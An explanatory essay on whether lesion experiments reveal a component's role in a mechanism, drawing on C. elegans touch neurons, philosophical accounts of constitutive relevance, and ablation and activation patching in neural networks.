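# Does disabling a component show its role in a mechanism? Lesion evidence compared with tests under normal operation

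## What does it mean to test a component's role in a mechanism?

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of components whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Biologists often explain phenomena by describing mechanisms. To explain how a heart pumps blood, for example, a physiologist identifies the parts involved and describes how they act on one another. Identifying those parts takes experiments, because a body has many parts that play no role in a given task. One common experiment is to destroy or silence a part and see what fails. The alternative is to leave the system's organisation intact and either observe the part while the system runs or change its activity slightly.

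### A worm that backs up

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and backs up when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use this reflex to explain what it takes for a part to belong to a mechanism, and we will use the same example here.

The phenomenon is what the mechanism does, described by the input that starts it and the output that ends it. In the worm, the input is the touch and the output is the backward movement. The phenomenon has to be specified first because parts belong to a mechanism only relative to something it does. Craver and colleagues write that there is no mechanism of the worm as such. They give the example of a stopped clock, whose gears people call parts of a clock because they first think of the clock running.

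A component is a part, together with its activity, that may or may not belong to the mechanism under study. The candidate here is ALML, a sensory neuron in the front half of the worm's body, and its activity is firing electrical spikes. If ALML is part of the mechanism responsible for the reversal, it has a relation to the reversal that philosophers call constitutive relevance and that many other things inside the worm lack.

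Anatomy narrows the search for components that might play a role. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) worked out the wiring from electron micrographs of serial sections through the animal. They counted six touch receptor neurons, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that pass signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons in the pathways for touch-induced movement. Three of the touch receptors serve the front of the body: ALML, its right-hand twin ALMR, and a single cell called AVM. Most experiments treat ALML and ALMR as one unit, "ALM".

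A component's constitutive relevance is different from its role in the worm's past. In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which cite an event's earlier causes, from constitutive explanations, which describe the parts and activities that make up the event. For the worm, the earlier causes include its evolution and its development from an egg. The distinction matters when interpreting lesion experiments. If a gene guided the growth of the neuron ALML and then became inactive, a worm without either the gene or the neuron would fail to reverse, but only the neuron would be active when a normal worm reverses. The failure by itself therefore doesn't show whether the missing component is part of the mechanism or was only needed for its development.

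### Three experiments on one neuron

Researchers have three standard ways to test ALML. Philosophers call them interlevel experiments because the experimenter either acts on a part and measures the behaviour of the whole, or activates the whole and measures the part.

The first test is to delete or inhibit the neuron, touch the worm and see whether it still reverses. Chalfie and colleagues did this for the touch circuit by killing the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and then examining how the animals behaved. *Noninvasive Mechanochemical Imaging in Unconstrained Caenorhabditis elegans* cites a laser experiment on ALM in which the worms almost never reversed in response to a tap and instead sped forward. Experimenters usually tap the surface under the worm, which shakes the rear of its body as well as the front, and *A high-throughput method to deliver targeted optogenetic stimulation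 to moving C. elegans* describes experiments in which activating two rear touch neurons was enough to make worms speed up. With ALM gone, the rear neurons probably acted unopposed. A deletion experiment therefore measures what the rest of the worm does without the neuron, which may differ from the normal behaviour with only that neuron's contribution removed.

The second experiment is to stimulate the neuron without touching the worm. Shipley, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans*, did this with optogenetics. They bred worms whose touch neurons carry a light-gated ion channel, so that light activates them. A tracking system followed each worm as it crawled forward and shone light for 2.7 seconds on ALM, on AVM or on both. Worms reversed in 8 of 14 trials with ALM, 6 of 12 with AVM and 9 of 13 with both. In every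 worm that reversed, calcium (a sign of neural activity) rose in AVA, a pair of interneurons further along the pathway. The researchers had first picked out worms that reversed when light covered the whole head, so the 8 in 14 does not estimate how often an ordinary worm would respond. *Flexible motor sequence generation during stereotyped escape responses* reports a much higher response rate when ALM and AVM were stimulated together, with no response in only about 10% of trials.

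The AVM result also complicates the first experiment. If AVM can start a reversal by itself, a worm that has lost only ALML might well still back up, because it still has AVM and ALMR. This would be redundancy, where two or more components can each produce the output alone. For simplicity, Craver and colleagues write as if removing ALML would stop the reversal.

The third experiment is to touch the worm and record from the neuron. Cho, Oakland and colleagues (2018), in *On-chip functional neuroimaging with mechanical stimulation in Caenorhabditis elegans larvae*, loaded young larvae into a channel about as wide as the animal and pressed on the front of the body with a flexible membrane. Calcium in ALM rose, and it peaked higher when they drove the membrane at 25 pounds per square inch than at 15. AWC, a neuron that senses chemicals, did not respond to typical mechanical stimuli in the same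 device, so the signal in ALM does not simply reflect squeezing. The experiment links touch to activity in ALM, but it cannot show the worm's reversal, because the channel keeps the worm nearly still so that the camera can follow the neuron. Older methods glued the worm down, which also kept it from reversing.

According to Craver and colleagues, each kind of experiment tests a different causal claim. Recording tests whether the touch changes ALML's activity while the worm reverses. Stimulation tests whether ALML's activity can produce a reversal, and deletion tests whether the touch needs ALML to produce one. Together, they can show that the neuron is on the causal path from touch to reversal. In 2021 Craver and colleagues proposed a formal criterion based on this combination, "matched interlevel experiments", to replace Craver's earlier "mutual manipulability". The evidence above for ALML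 comes from experiments done under different conditions. The ablated worms felt a tap, the stimulated worms felt no touch and came from a selected group, and the recorded worms were larvae in a channel.

### What counts as an intervention

Deleting and stimulating are both interventions, and the philosopher James Woodward gives that word a precise meaning. On his account, X causes Y if intervening on X can change Y. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y only through X. If the change also affects Y by another route, the experimenter cannot tell which route produced the effect.

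A test that shines light on a worm's head to activate ALM can go wrong, because the worm might reverse after sensing the light in some other way. The light-gated channel works only in the presence of a chemical called all-trans retinal, which the worms take in with their food, so Shipley and colleagues raised some worms without it and shone the same light. The share of worms that reversed depended on the retinal, which is evidence against the worms having sensed the light in another way. Recording from AVA also required constant light, which fell on a small portion of the fibre that runs forward from ALM, so they discarded worms that reacted to this light alone.

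Woodward's condition does not limit how drastic the change may be. Killing the neuron ALML with a laser, without harming anything else, counts as an intervention, and so does slightly changing its firing rate. If lesions are weaker evidence, then, it is not because they fail to be interventions.

Recording experiments raised a puzzle. A researcher who taps the worm seems to intervene on the whole reversal and measure the effect on one of its parts, ALML's firing, but a whole does not cause its own parts. Craver and colleagues answer that the researcher intervenes on the input. The tap comes before the firing, is distinct from it and can cause it in the ordinary way.

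### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Discussions of these experiments often contrast "inhibitory" interventions, which turn a component's activity down, with "excitatory" ones, which turn it up. Either kind can break the system's organisation or leave it intact, so this contrast is independent of the one between damaging a system and running it. ALML gives an example of each combination.

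| | Organisation broken | Organisation left intact |
|---|---|---|
| Activity turned down | Kill ALML with a laser | During a firm touch, lower ALML's firing to the rate that a light touch evokes |
| Activity turned up | Drive ALML so hard that it dies | During a light touch, raise ALML's firing to the rate that a firm touch evokes |

The bottom left entry comes from Craver and colleagues, who note that overstimulation can kill ALML, but brushing the worm with a hair cannot. The right-hand column describes experiments one could aim for. These experiments make sense because ALM's response is graded, as Cho and colleagues found, so the neuron can take a range of ordinary values.

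Removing, deleting, destroying or fully silencing a component is a lesion-style intervention. Changing its activity to another value that it takes in ordinary operation is a within-range intervention. Much real stimulation is hard to classify as one or the other. Shipley and colleagues could not image a neuron that carried both the light-gated channel and the calcium indicator, so they could not compare the activity of the touch neuron ALM under the light with its activity under a touch. *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation* reports that, over 2,444 presentations of a one-second light to worms with the channel in all six touch neurons, the behaviour was quantitatively similar to the response to a tap. This makes it more plausible that the artificial activity resembles natural activity, though different patterns of firing could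 lead to the same movements.

What counts as ordinary operation also depends on context. *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that stimulating interneurons in the reversal pathway, except AVA, is less likely to make a worm reverse if it has begun to turn. Cho and colleagues found much weaker neural responses to touch in larvae in a sleep-like state. An activity level that is routine in one state may therefore be rare in another. Similarly, a neuron may well be quiet when nobody is touching the worm, so silencing it during touch can set it to an ordinary activity level in a situation where that level never normally occurs.

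A test under normal operation is any test that leaves the organisation intact, which covers both recording tests and within-range interventions. A recording test disturbs the component least, but it can pick up activity that accompanies the reversal without contributing to it, as when a neuron merely receives a copy of the signal. A within-range intervention shows whether the component's activity makes a difference, but it may miss a real contribution if the change is small or other components compensate. It also requires a tool precise enough to set the activity to a natural value.

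### The same tests in neural networks

Researchers run similar experiments on artificial neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each number it computes on the way is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block that processes each position separately. Each of these adds its result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position that later layers take as input. The network finally gives every possible next word or word-piece a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to measure a component's contribution. Researchers run the network on an input $x$, let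 the component $z$ take its natural value $z_1$, and compute some measure $m$ of the output. They then run the same input with $z$ forced to another value $z_2$ and compute $m$ again. The difference, $m(x \mid z=z_1) - m(x \mid do(z=z_2))$, is the component's indirect effect, where "do" marks a value the researcher has imposed. The procedure is an ablation if $z_2$ is zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Deleting the component's weights, the learned numbers that fix how it computes, is also an ablation. If $z_2$ is the value the component takes on a different input, the procedure is activation patching. Patching in the worm would mean giving ALML, during a light touch, the firing it shows during a firm one.

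Does removing a component give weaker evidence about its role in a mechanism than tests that leave the system's organisation intact, and if so, for which claims about that role? Recordings and interventions that keep the component within its normal range can also mislead, so the comparison has to include their errors as well as those of lesions.

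## What must be shown before a component counts as part of a mechanism?

Killing ALML can show that a worm reverses less often without it. To conclude that ALML is part of the mechanism, we also need an account of what makes something part of a mechanism and which results would establish it. Much of the recent debate starts from the account in the philosopher Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if an experimenter can change the whole by changing the part, and change the part by changing the whole. He called this mutual manipulability.

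### Mutual manipulability

Craver and colleagues restate the 2007 account as three conditions. Applied to the worm, they are:

1. ALML is part of the worm.
2. Some intervention on ALML's firing changes the worm's reversal.
3. Some intervention on the worm's reversal changes ALML's firing.

Conditions 2 and 3 must hold in the circumstances the explanation is about. Research on spatial memory in rats is an example. According to *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, researchers detected activity in the hippocampus as rats found their way through familiar mazes. They also inhibited the hippocampus and looked at how this affected the rats' ability to navigate.

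Craver offered the three conditions as sufficient for relevance, not as necessary. He also gave a sufficient condition for irrelevance, which is that the experimenter can manipulate neither the whole through the part nor the part through the whole. Let $B$ mean that changing the part changes the whole, $T$ that changing the whole changes the part, and $R$ that the part is constitutively relevant. Then, for anything inside the worm,

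$$B \land T \Rightarrow R \qquad\qquad \lnot B \land \lnot T \Rightarrow \lnot R$$

If only one of $B$ and $T$ holds, neither formula applies and the part's status is undecided. A successful lesion experiment establishes $B$ but gives no information about $T$, so on the 2007 account it can't show by itself whether the part belongs to the mechanism. For example, people can complete word stems (supply the rest of a word from its first letters) only while their hearts are beating. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025) point out in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver treated the heartbeat as a background condition, not as part of the mechanism for completing words.

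Baumgartner and Casini, who are critics of the account, argue that Craver needed more than a sufficient condition. He wanted to tell good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, and he held that a good one names all and only the relevant components. That requires a way to exclude things. For example, Craver excluded the changes in brain blood flow that occur while people perform cognitive tasks, because preventing the increase in flow would not stop anyone from performing the task. In the notation above, $T$ holds for blood flow and $B$ fails, and the formulas leave that case undecided even though Craver ruled blood flow out.

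The dispute affects how to interpret a lesion that has no effect. If $B$ is necessary for relevance, one such lesion is enough to exclude a component. If it isn't, the component may still be relevant but have a backup, as ALML has in ALMR and AVM. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) adds that the 2007 account assumes experimenters have cancelled out any compensation. So even on the stricter reading, a lesion without effect excludes a component only if nothing else in the system made up for the loss.

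### The incoherence objection

Baumgartner and Gebharter's main argument is that no experiment can meet condition 3. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Cells in the leaf joints release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. To meet condition 3, an experimenter would have to intervene on the folding and thereby change the potassium release. The argument against this goes as follows:

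1. The folding cannot change unless something about the parts changes too. (Philosophers say that the folding supervenes on what the parts do.)
2. So anything that changes the folding, such as a touch, also changes at least one part. Suppose that part is the potassium release.
3. The touch might change the folding, which then changes the potassium release. It might change the potassium release, which then changes the folding. Or it might change both along separate paths.
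4. A whole and its own part are not cause and effect. Craver and most others in this debate accept this, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Only the separate paths remain.
5. On Woodward's definition, an intervention on the folding may affect the potassium release only through the folding. A touch that gets there by a separate path is therefore not an intervention on the folding at all.

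The same reasoning applies to anything else that moves the leaves, and to every other mechanism. If mutual manipulability is necessary for relevance, no part is relevant to anything. If it is only sufficient, the account avoids that absurd conclusion, but no part ever meets the condition. Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), describes the same conflict as a tension among Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's account, and the arguments against causation between wholes and parts.

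This objection does not apply to lesions, the most destructive of the experiments that mutual manipulability relies on. The parts can change without the whole changing, so an experimenter can intervene on a part alone, and Baumgartner and Gebharter say that such interventions may well exist. If they are right, the problem for mutual manipulability is with the recording test, its least disruptive experiment.

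Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Bert Leuridan accepted in 2012 that constitutive relevance is a special, two-way kind of causation. Woodward loosened his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts directly, but Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this makes wholes and parts causes of each other. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* keeps mutual manipulability and applies it to stages of the phenomenon. She argues that a component can cause a stage of the phenomenon even though it does not cause the whole. On her view, killing ALML would presumably show that its firing causes some later stage of the reversal.

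### The reply: from input to output

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, but they deny that experimenters do this, since touching the worm intervenes on the input. Their 2021 account treats the phenomenon as a process in which the touch causes ALML to fire and the firing causes the reversal through further steps. Baumgartner and Gebharter did not include this structure in their list of possible causal structures because they represented the whole movement with a single variable.

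The criterion of matched interlevel experiments is again only a sufficient condition. It combines three experimental results with a requirement that the experiments match. The table lists the three results for ALML. Its right-hand column draws on Baumgartner and Casini, who worked out which causal structures are compatible with each result.

| Condition | What the experimenter does | Result required | What the result leaves open |
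|---|---|---|---|
| CR1i (inhibit) | Touches the worm while preventing or inhibiting ALML's firing | The reversal changes or does not happen | Whether the touch acts through ALML, or the reversal just needs ALML to be there |
| CR1e (stimulate) | Makes ALML fire | The worm reverses | Whether a touch makes ALML fire |
| CR2* (record) | Touches the worm, sees it reverse, and records from ALML | ALML fires | Whether the firing contributes to the reversal or is a side effect of the touch |

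Inhibition alone cannot show that a component is a necessary link between input and output, although Craver and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of this. Removing a standing condition can produce the same failure as removing a link. In Baumgartner and Casini's example, a burning match starts a forest fire. The fire needs oxygen, but the match does not supply it, so oxygen is a standing condition and not a link between the match and the fire. Recording can distinguish a link from a standing condition because it shows whether the input changes the component. Baumgartner and Casini therefore think that recording combined with either inhibition or stimulation would be enough to place a component on a path from input to output.

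The recording must come from an occasion when the output occurs. Cho and colleagues recorded from ALM in larvae held almost still in a narrow channel, so their result does not meet CR2* as Craver and colleagues word it. In any case, the worm is more an illustration than a case study. Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, calls the three worm experiments imagined, since Craver and colleagues cite no journal articles that report them.

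Real experiments on monkeys come closer to meeting the criterion. Aizawa takes the example from the philosopher Prychitko, who proposed a forerunner of the 2021 account. The monkeys watched a display of moving dots and reported whether the motion was up or down by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters could make the task harder by having fewer dots move together. The component was MT, an area of the visual cortex with cells that respond to motion.

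- Newsome and Paré (1988) injected a toxin into MT. Trained monkeys had managed the task when about 1.8% of the dots moved together. After the injection this threshold rose by 400 to 800% for the side opposite the lesion and did not change for the other side.
- Salzman and colleagues (1990) stimulated columns of MT cells that prefer one direction of motion, and this biased the monkeys' perception towards that direction.
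- Britten and colleagues (1992) recorded from single MT neurons during the task. The responses of single neurons typically accounted for how well the animals could detect the motion.

Unlike the worm experiments, all three experiments have the same input and output, but they differ in the component they test. The toxin destroyed parts of MT, the electrode stimulated a column of cells, and the recordings came from single neurons. Strictly, then, the lesion supports a claim about MT, while the recordings support a claim about particular neurons in it.

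### The matching condition

Even when experiments target the right neuron, their results may not be combinable if "activity" means different things in each. Craver and colleagues therefore require that the activity an experimenter inhibits or stimulates be the same kind as the activity recorded, and that the two ranges of values overlap. They give two examples in which this requirement is not met.

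Suppose that touching a worm's head makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then drives the same neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. This does not show what the bursts do, because touch never produces the steady train. Calling both firing patterns "activation" would wrongly suggest that the activity seen during the behaviour has been shown to produce it.

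The other example is about amounts. Brushing the worm raises ALML's firing rate, and a high enough rate kills the cell, which is known as excitotoxicity. But these two causal relations don't form a chain, because brushing never raises the rate that far.

Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or of how much overlap is enough.

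### Does a deletion match?

Both examples involve stimulation. Craver and colleagues don't say whether deleting a component satisfies the matching condition. Their wording supports two readings, so any answer is an inference from it.

On a lenient reading, the condition concerns the activity that the experimenter removes. A touch cannot make a dead neuron fire, and the recordings detected that firing in healthy worms, so deletion meets the condition almost automatically. Craver and colleagues introduce the inhibitory experiment as one that deletes or inhibits a component, and it would be strange if a standard lesion could never meet their criterion. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* likewise describes results as matching when the phenomenon changes after researchers prevent the behaviour they saw during it. Baumgartner and Casini also seem to read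 the condition leniently. In one of their examples, an experimenter forces a component to zero, and they count the condition as met because the stimulated value agrees with the recorded one, without asking whether the zero matches anything.

On a strict reading, the condition is about the value the experimenter sets. Craver and colleagues also write that the changes an experimenter makes to a component should have the same values as the changes in the recordings. A recording compares ALML at rest with ALML during a touch. If the neuron is quiet at rest, silencing it during a touch moves it between the same two values in the opposite direction, so silencing can match. Deletion can't, because it doesn't set the firing to any value. It removes the cell, along with anything else the cell did for its neighbours, and no recording from a healthy worm shows ALML in that state.

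The wording of the condition favours the lenient reading, but its purpose is to rule out chains whose links hold only at different values, which favours the strict one. Baumgartner and Casini describe a simplified medical case of such a chain. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow, but the drug cannot lower it that far. An experimenter who eliminated testosterone would see hair grow, and one who gave the drug and measured testosterone would see it fall. Both results would be correct, yet the drug would not make hair grow by this route.

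Something similar could happen with a neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ALML fires 5 times a second at rest and 20 times during a touch. Suppose also that the interneurons need at least 2 spikes a second from ALML before they can respond to AVM, and that anything above 2 makes no difference. Killing ALML would stop the reversal, and touching the worm would raise ALML's firing, so ALML would pass both the lesion test and the recording test. But lowering ALML's firing from 20 to 5 during a touch would not affect the reversal, because the resting rate is already more than the interneurons need.

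A stimulation experiment would expose this case, because raising ALML from 5 to 20 without a touch would not make the worm reverse. The full 2021 criterion therefore handles this case even if deletions match. A lesion and a recording are enough only if the experimenter also keeps the inhibited neuron within its recorded range.

### Betweenness

Craver and colleagues distinguish constitutive relevance from the experimental evidence for it. They argue that the relation itself is causal betweenness, meaning that the input contributes to producing the component's activity, and that activity contributes to producing the output.

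Hans Reichenbach defined causal betweenness in terms of probabilities in 1956, before the mechanism debate began. Roughly, B lies between A and C if B makes C more likely than A does, and if A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B has happened. Salmon objected that a step on the way to an outcome can make that outcome less likely. When a football goes into the goal off the referee's head, the bounce is part of how the goal came about, even if it made a goal less likely. A component can therefore be causally between input and output even if lesioning it makes the output more likely.

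Baumgartner and Casini argue that the three experiments do not establish betweenness in this sense. They construct a system in which the input can reach the output through the component under test or through another link. A background condition with three settings controls which connections work:

- In setting 1, the background itself switches the component on, and the output needs both the component and the other link. Inhibiting the component stops the output.
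- In setting 2, stimulating the component produces the output, but the input does not activate the component.
- In setting 3, the input activates the component and the output follows, but only because of the other link.

An experimenter who happened to inhibit the component in setting 1, stimulate it in setting 2 and record from it in setting 3 would get every result the 2021 account requires, with matching values. Yet the input does not act on the output through the component in any of these settings.

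This is a serious problem for evidence gathered from different preparations. The worm experiments in the last section are an example, and the weaker effect of stimulation in a turning worm suggests that background conditions matter in this animal. Craver and colleagues could answer by requiring all three experiments to share the same background. The 2007 account had a clause about the relevant conditions, but the 2021 conditions omit it. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a different experiment, carried out in one stable setting. The researcher holds the other link at the value it would have had without the input, changes the input, and checks whether the output still changes. In their example, the output never changes. This test requires knowing the other paths in advance.

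Craver and colleagues count some standing conditions as components, such as the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle. Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between the pedalling and the motion. If it counts anyway, then gravity and moderate temperatures seem to count too. The 2007 account could have excluded them, because it required components to be parts of the thing that acts, but the 2021 account dropped that requirement. If standing conditions are components, a lesion that disables the system has usually damaged a component. If they aren't, someone must also show that the input changes the damaged part before it counts as one.

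### Constitution or causation

The 2021 reply avoids the incoherence objection by turning a question about wholes and parts into a question about causes. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that this gives up what was distinctive about constitution. Using classic experiments on the action potential (the electrical spike of a neuron), she argues that work meeting the 2021 requirements establishes causal mediation, meaning that one thing affects another through something in between, and that the results don't require a separate relation of constitution. Craver and colleagues also write that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation, so the disagreement is over whether anything important is lost. Şerban does not think the experiments lose any value. If she is right, lesions and the other two experiments all provide evidence about causes, and failing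 to show constitution is not a special disadvantage of lesions.

Baumgartner and Casini agree that the 2021 account makes constitutive explanation a form of causal explanation. They add that if the phenomenon is the relation between touch and reversal, tapping the worm changes only the input. Changing the phenomenon would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. By that standard, the lesion changes the phenomenon, since a worm without ALML may respond differently to the same touch.

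Their own theory, no de-coupling, keeps constitution separate from causation. It turns the incoherence objection into a definition: what marks out a set of components is that nobody can change the phenomenon without changing at least one of them. An activity is constitutively relevant if and only if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** The activities in the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
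- **Coupling.** Every cause of the phenomenon under consideration is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
- **Minimality.** Taking any activity out of the set would break the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives when researchers bring further causes into consideration.

Unlike the 2021 criterion, this criterion can also exclude things, but only provisionally. Researchers have to keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without affecting any member of the set, and they can never be certain that they have looked far enough. A single lesion helps mainly by showing that a proposed set is incomplete. If someone claimed that ALML's firing was the only constituent of the reversal, killing the motor neurons would refute the claim, because the worm would stop reversing while ALML still fired. Killing ALML shows only that one cause affects both the neuron and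 the behaviour, not that every cause of the reversal affects the set to which ALML belongs.

Aizawa requires less of experiments. He treats a lesion result as something that needs explaining. When the experimenter touched the worm and inhibited ALML, the worm failed to turn. One explanation is that ALML's firing is part of what the turning consists in, and this explanation gains some support because it would account for the result. It loses that support if another explanation turns out to be better. Aizawa also argues that scientists use experiments that stay at one level, which the 2021 criterion does not cover. Hodgkin and Huxley controlled the voltage across a nerve fibre, measured the current, and inferred a flow of sodium ions that they had not measured. Kistler (2025) also gives such experiments a central role and builds a multi-level model from experiments at the separate levels. Craver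 and colleagues can accept much of this, since they never claimed that their three experiments were the only way to show that a component belongs to a mechanism, and they mention timing, anatomy and correlations as other ways.

On Aizawa's approach, a lesion can support a component's membership in a mechanism without proving it, and the strength of that support depends on which other explanations remain. If a worm no longer reverses after losing the neuron ALML, the other explanations include damage to a neighbouring cell, the loss of a standing condition that ALML used to supply, and a reaction by the rest of the circuit to ALML's absence.

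## Why might removing a component say less than changing it within its normal range?

If a worm stops reversing after it loses the neuron ALML, an experimenter might use that result to support any of three claims:

1. The presence claim: the worm needs ALML in order to reverse.
2. The path claim: a touch changes ALML's firing, and that firing helps to produce the reversal.
3. The operation claim: ALML does a particular job, such as signalling how hard the touch was.

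The presence claim can be true while the path claim is false, as with the oxygen that a forest fire needs. The path claim can also be true while the presence claim is false, if ALML contributes to a normal reversal but a backup lets the worm reverse without it. The operation claim goes further than the path claim, because a neuron can be on the path without anyone knowing what it does there.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the behaviour, and its causal role is what it does. They point out that the effect of an intervention, whether a small adjustment or a removal, may fit several accounts of the component's role.

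In complete darkness, a barn owl can turn its head to within a few degrees of a sound. Dewey (2024), in *Anatomy’s role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*, describes the mechanism as a chain of ten parts with no branches or feedback. One part separates the sound into frequencies, another discards information about loudness, and another turns the time difference between the ears into a position on a map. Because the chain has no bypass, removing any of the neural parts would presumably leave the owl unable to find the sound. An experimenter could remove each one in turn, see the same deficit every time, and still not know which part does which job.

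Dewey leaves four areas of the owl's nervous system out of the mechanism, including the optic tectum. In the dark, the tectum holds the same map of sound direction as the area before it and passes the map on to the neurons that control the head. Dewey excludes it because it doesn't transform the information in any relevant way. Craver and colleagues would presumably include it, since it lies causally between input and output. A lesion and a small change to the tectum's activity would both disturb the head turn, so neither would settle whether the tectum belongs in the mechanism. To find out what a component does, Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the proposed operation, then deriving predictions from it about where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay roughly the same.

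There are five common reasons for thinking that removal gives weaker evidence than a change within the normal range.

### 1. Removal changes more than its target

Better tools can reduce accidental damage, such as a laser harming neighbouring cells, but even a perfect tool that removes a part also removes its relations to the other parts. Dewey argues that these relations belong in the explanation and that they include more than causal links. In the owl, information about a sound passes from the scale of the whole animal down to a small cluster of neurons, then back up to a movement of the head. Dewey thinks this order matters because a code held in a small cluster is less vulnerable to noise on its way to the motor system. A lesion along the route both removes a part and disrupts the order, so it can't show how much each contributed.

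In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar argument using machines, asking how anyone could understand the brain by removing bits of it if that doesn't work for a gadget. He said that brain functions aren't laid out side by side "like sardines in a tin", because the parts interact. For example, pulling the fuse from a radio stops the sound, but the fuse doesn't produce sound.

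Gregory thought the brain could be analysed, and in *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961) he criticised Gestalt psychologists for holding that the causal relations between parts could never explain an organic whole. He also said in the interview that brain imaging, which is a recording test, has the same sort of problem as removal. A scanner shows that an area has become more active, but researchers still have to work out how that relates to activity in the rest of the brain. Bechtel, in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, writes that researchers often can't answer their question with one technique and have to combine results from several.

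Changing a component within its normal range also affects the rest of the system, but the other parts still receive the kinds of signals they normally do, which is an advantage over removal. This advantage is smaller when the new value is ordinary in itself but unusual in its setting, such as when ALML is quiet during a touch.

### 2. The rest of the system may compensate

Destroying the balance organ in one of a vertebrate's ears biases the animal's gaze towards the damaged side, even when its head is still. The bias disappears within two or three days. The organ doesn't grow back and the nerve cells from that ear keep firing abnormally, so the brain must have adjusted. Someone testing the animal on the first day would conclude that a steady gaze needs both organs, but someone testing it a week later would conclude that it doesn't. Neither result isolates what the organ contributed before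 the damage.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar difference between silencing a song region in zebra finches and permanently destroying it. They also note that later components of a neural network can offset part of an ablation's effect. Craver's 2007 account assumes that experimenters have cancelled out such changes, which is therefore difficult to achieve in a living animal.

However, small changes can be easier to compensate for than large ones. If a heater weakens slightly, a thermostat runs it for longer and the room stays at the same temperature, but if someone removes the heater, the room gets cold. In a system that regulates itself, a lesion may therefore reveal a component's role when a change within its normal range would not.

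### 3. Redundancy hides real components

Craver and colleagues use the kidneys as an example of redundancy. Either kidney can regulate plasma osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in blood plasma) on its own, though normally both do so together. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and osmolality doesn't change unless the system is under heavy strain. Someone who relied on the removal test would wrongly conclude that the missing kidney had played no part.

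Slightly reducing one kidney's function would have the same problem as removing it, since the other kidney can cover a small loss even more easily. Redundancy therefore limits what either intervention can show. Recording the activity of both kidneys would work better here, because it would show both responding.

Baumgartner and Casini think the standard test for a contributing cause handles this case. To apply it to the kidneys, an experimenter would prevent one kidney from responding, change the input (for example, by having the person drink a lot of water), and check whether the other kidney corrects the concentration. The experimenter has to know about both kidneys to set this up.

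Researchers can also uncover redundancy by combining lesion-style interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. While the mice waited, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity changed but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. This result alone didn't show where the recovery came from. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side could maintain the preparatory activity and help restore it in the other.

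### 4. Removal also picks out standing conditions

The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Pedalling achieves nothing if either part is missing, so a removal test gives the same result for both. But pedalling turns the spindle without changing the bracket, and the bicycle could also be driven by turning the spindle directly, though not by adjusting the bracket.

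Craver was aware of this kind of problem in 2007. In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, he said that neuroscientists have to distinguish components from background conditions, mere correlates, and effects that contribute nothing further. He intended mutual manipulability as a way to make these distinctions.

Within-range interventions can pick out standing conditions too. Dust, moisture and rust change the friction in a bicycle's bracket, and more friction slows the bicycle down, so changing the friction within its ordinary range affects the output. To find out that the bracket isn't on the path, an experimenter has to vary the pedalling and see that the bracket doesn't respond. Other standing conditions, such as the structure of a neurotransmitter in the worm, hardly vary. They have no other ordinary value for an experimenter to set, so within-range interventions can't make them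 look like links in the path.

Baumgartner and Casini mention a statistical way to identify standing conditions without removing anything. Suppose a survey of many bicycles finds no relation between how hard the riders pedal and how well the brackets work. Among the bicycles that aren't moving, however, a bracket is more likely to have failed if its rider is pedalling hard. Statisticians call the movement a collider because it has two separate causes. The pattern indicates that the pedalling and the bracket each affect the movement, and that the pedalling doesn't act through the bracket.

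### 5. One deletion gives one point

Let $f(a)$ be the output when a component's activity is $a$. A deletion compares $f$ at the usual activity with, at best, $f(0)$. A large difference could mean that the output rises steadily with activity, or that it needs only a little activity, as in the invented example where 2 spikes a second from ALML were enough. A deletion alone doesn't show which is true. The matching condition in the 2021 criterion is meant to help with cases like this.

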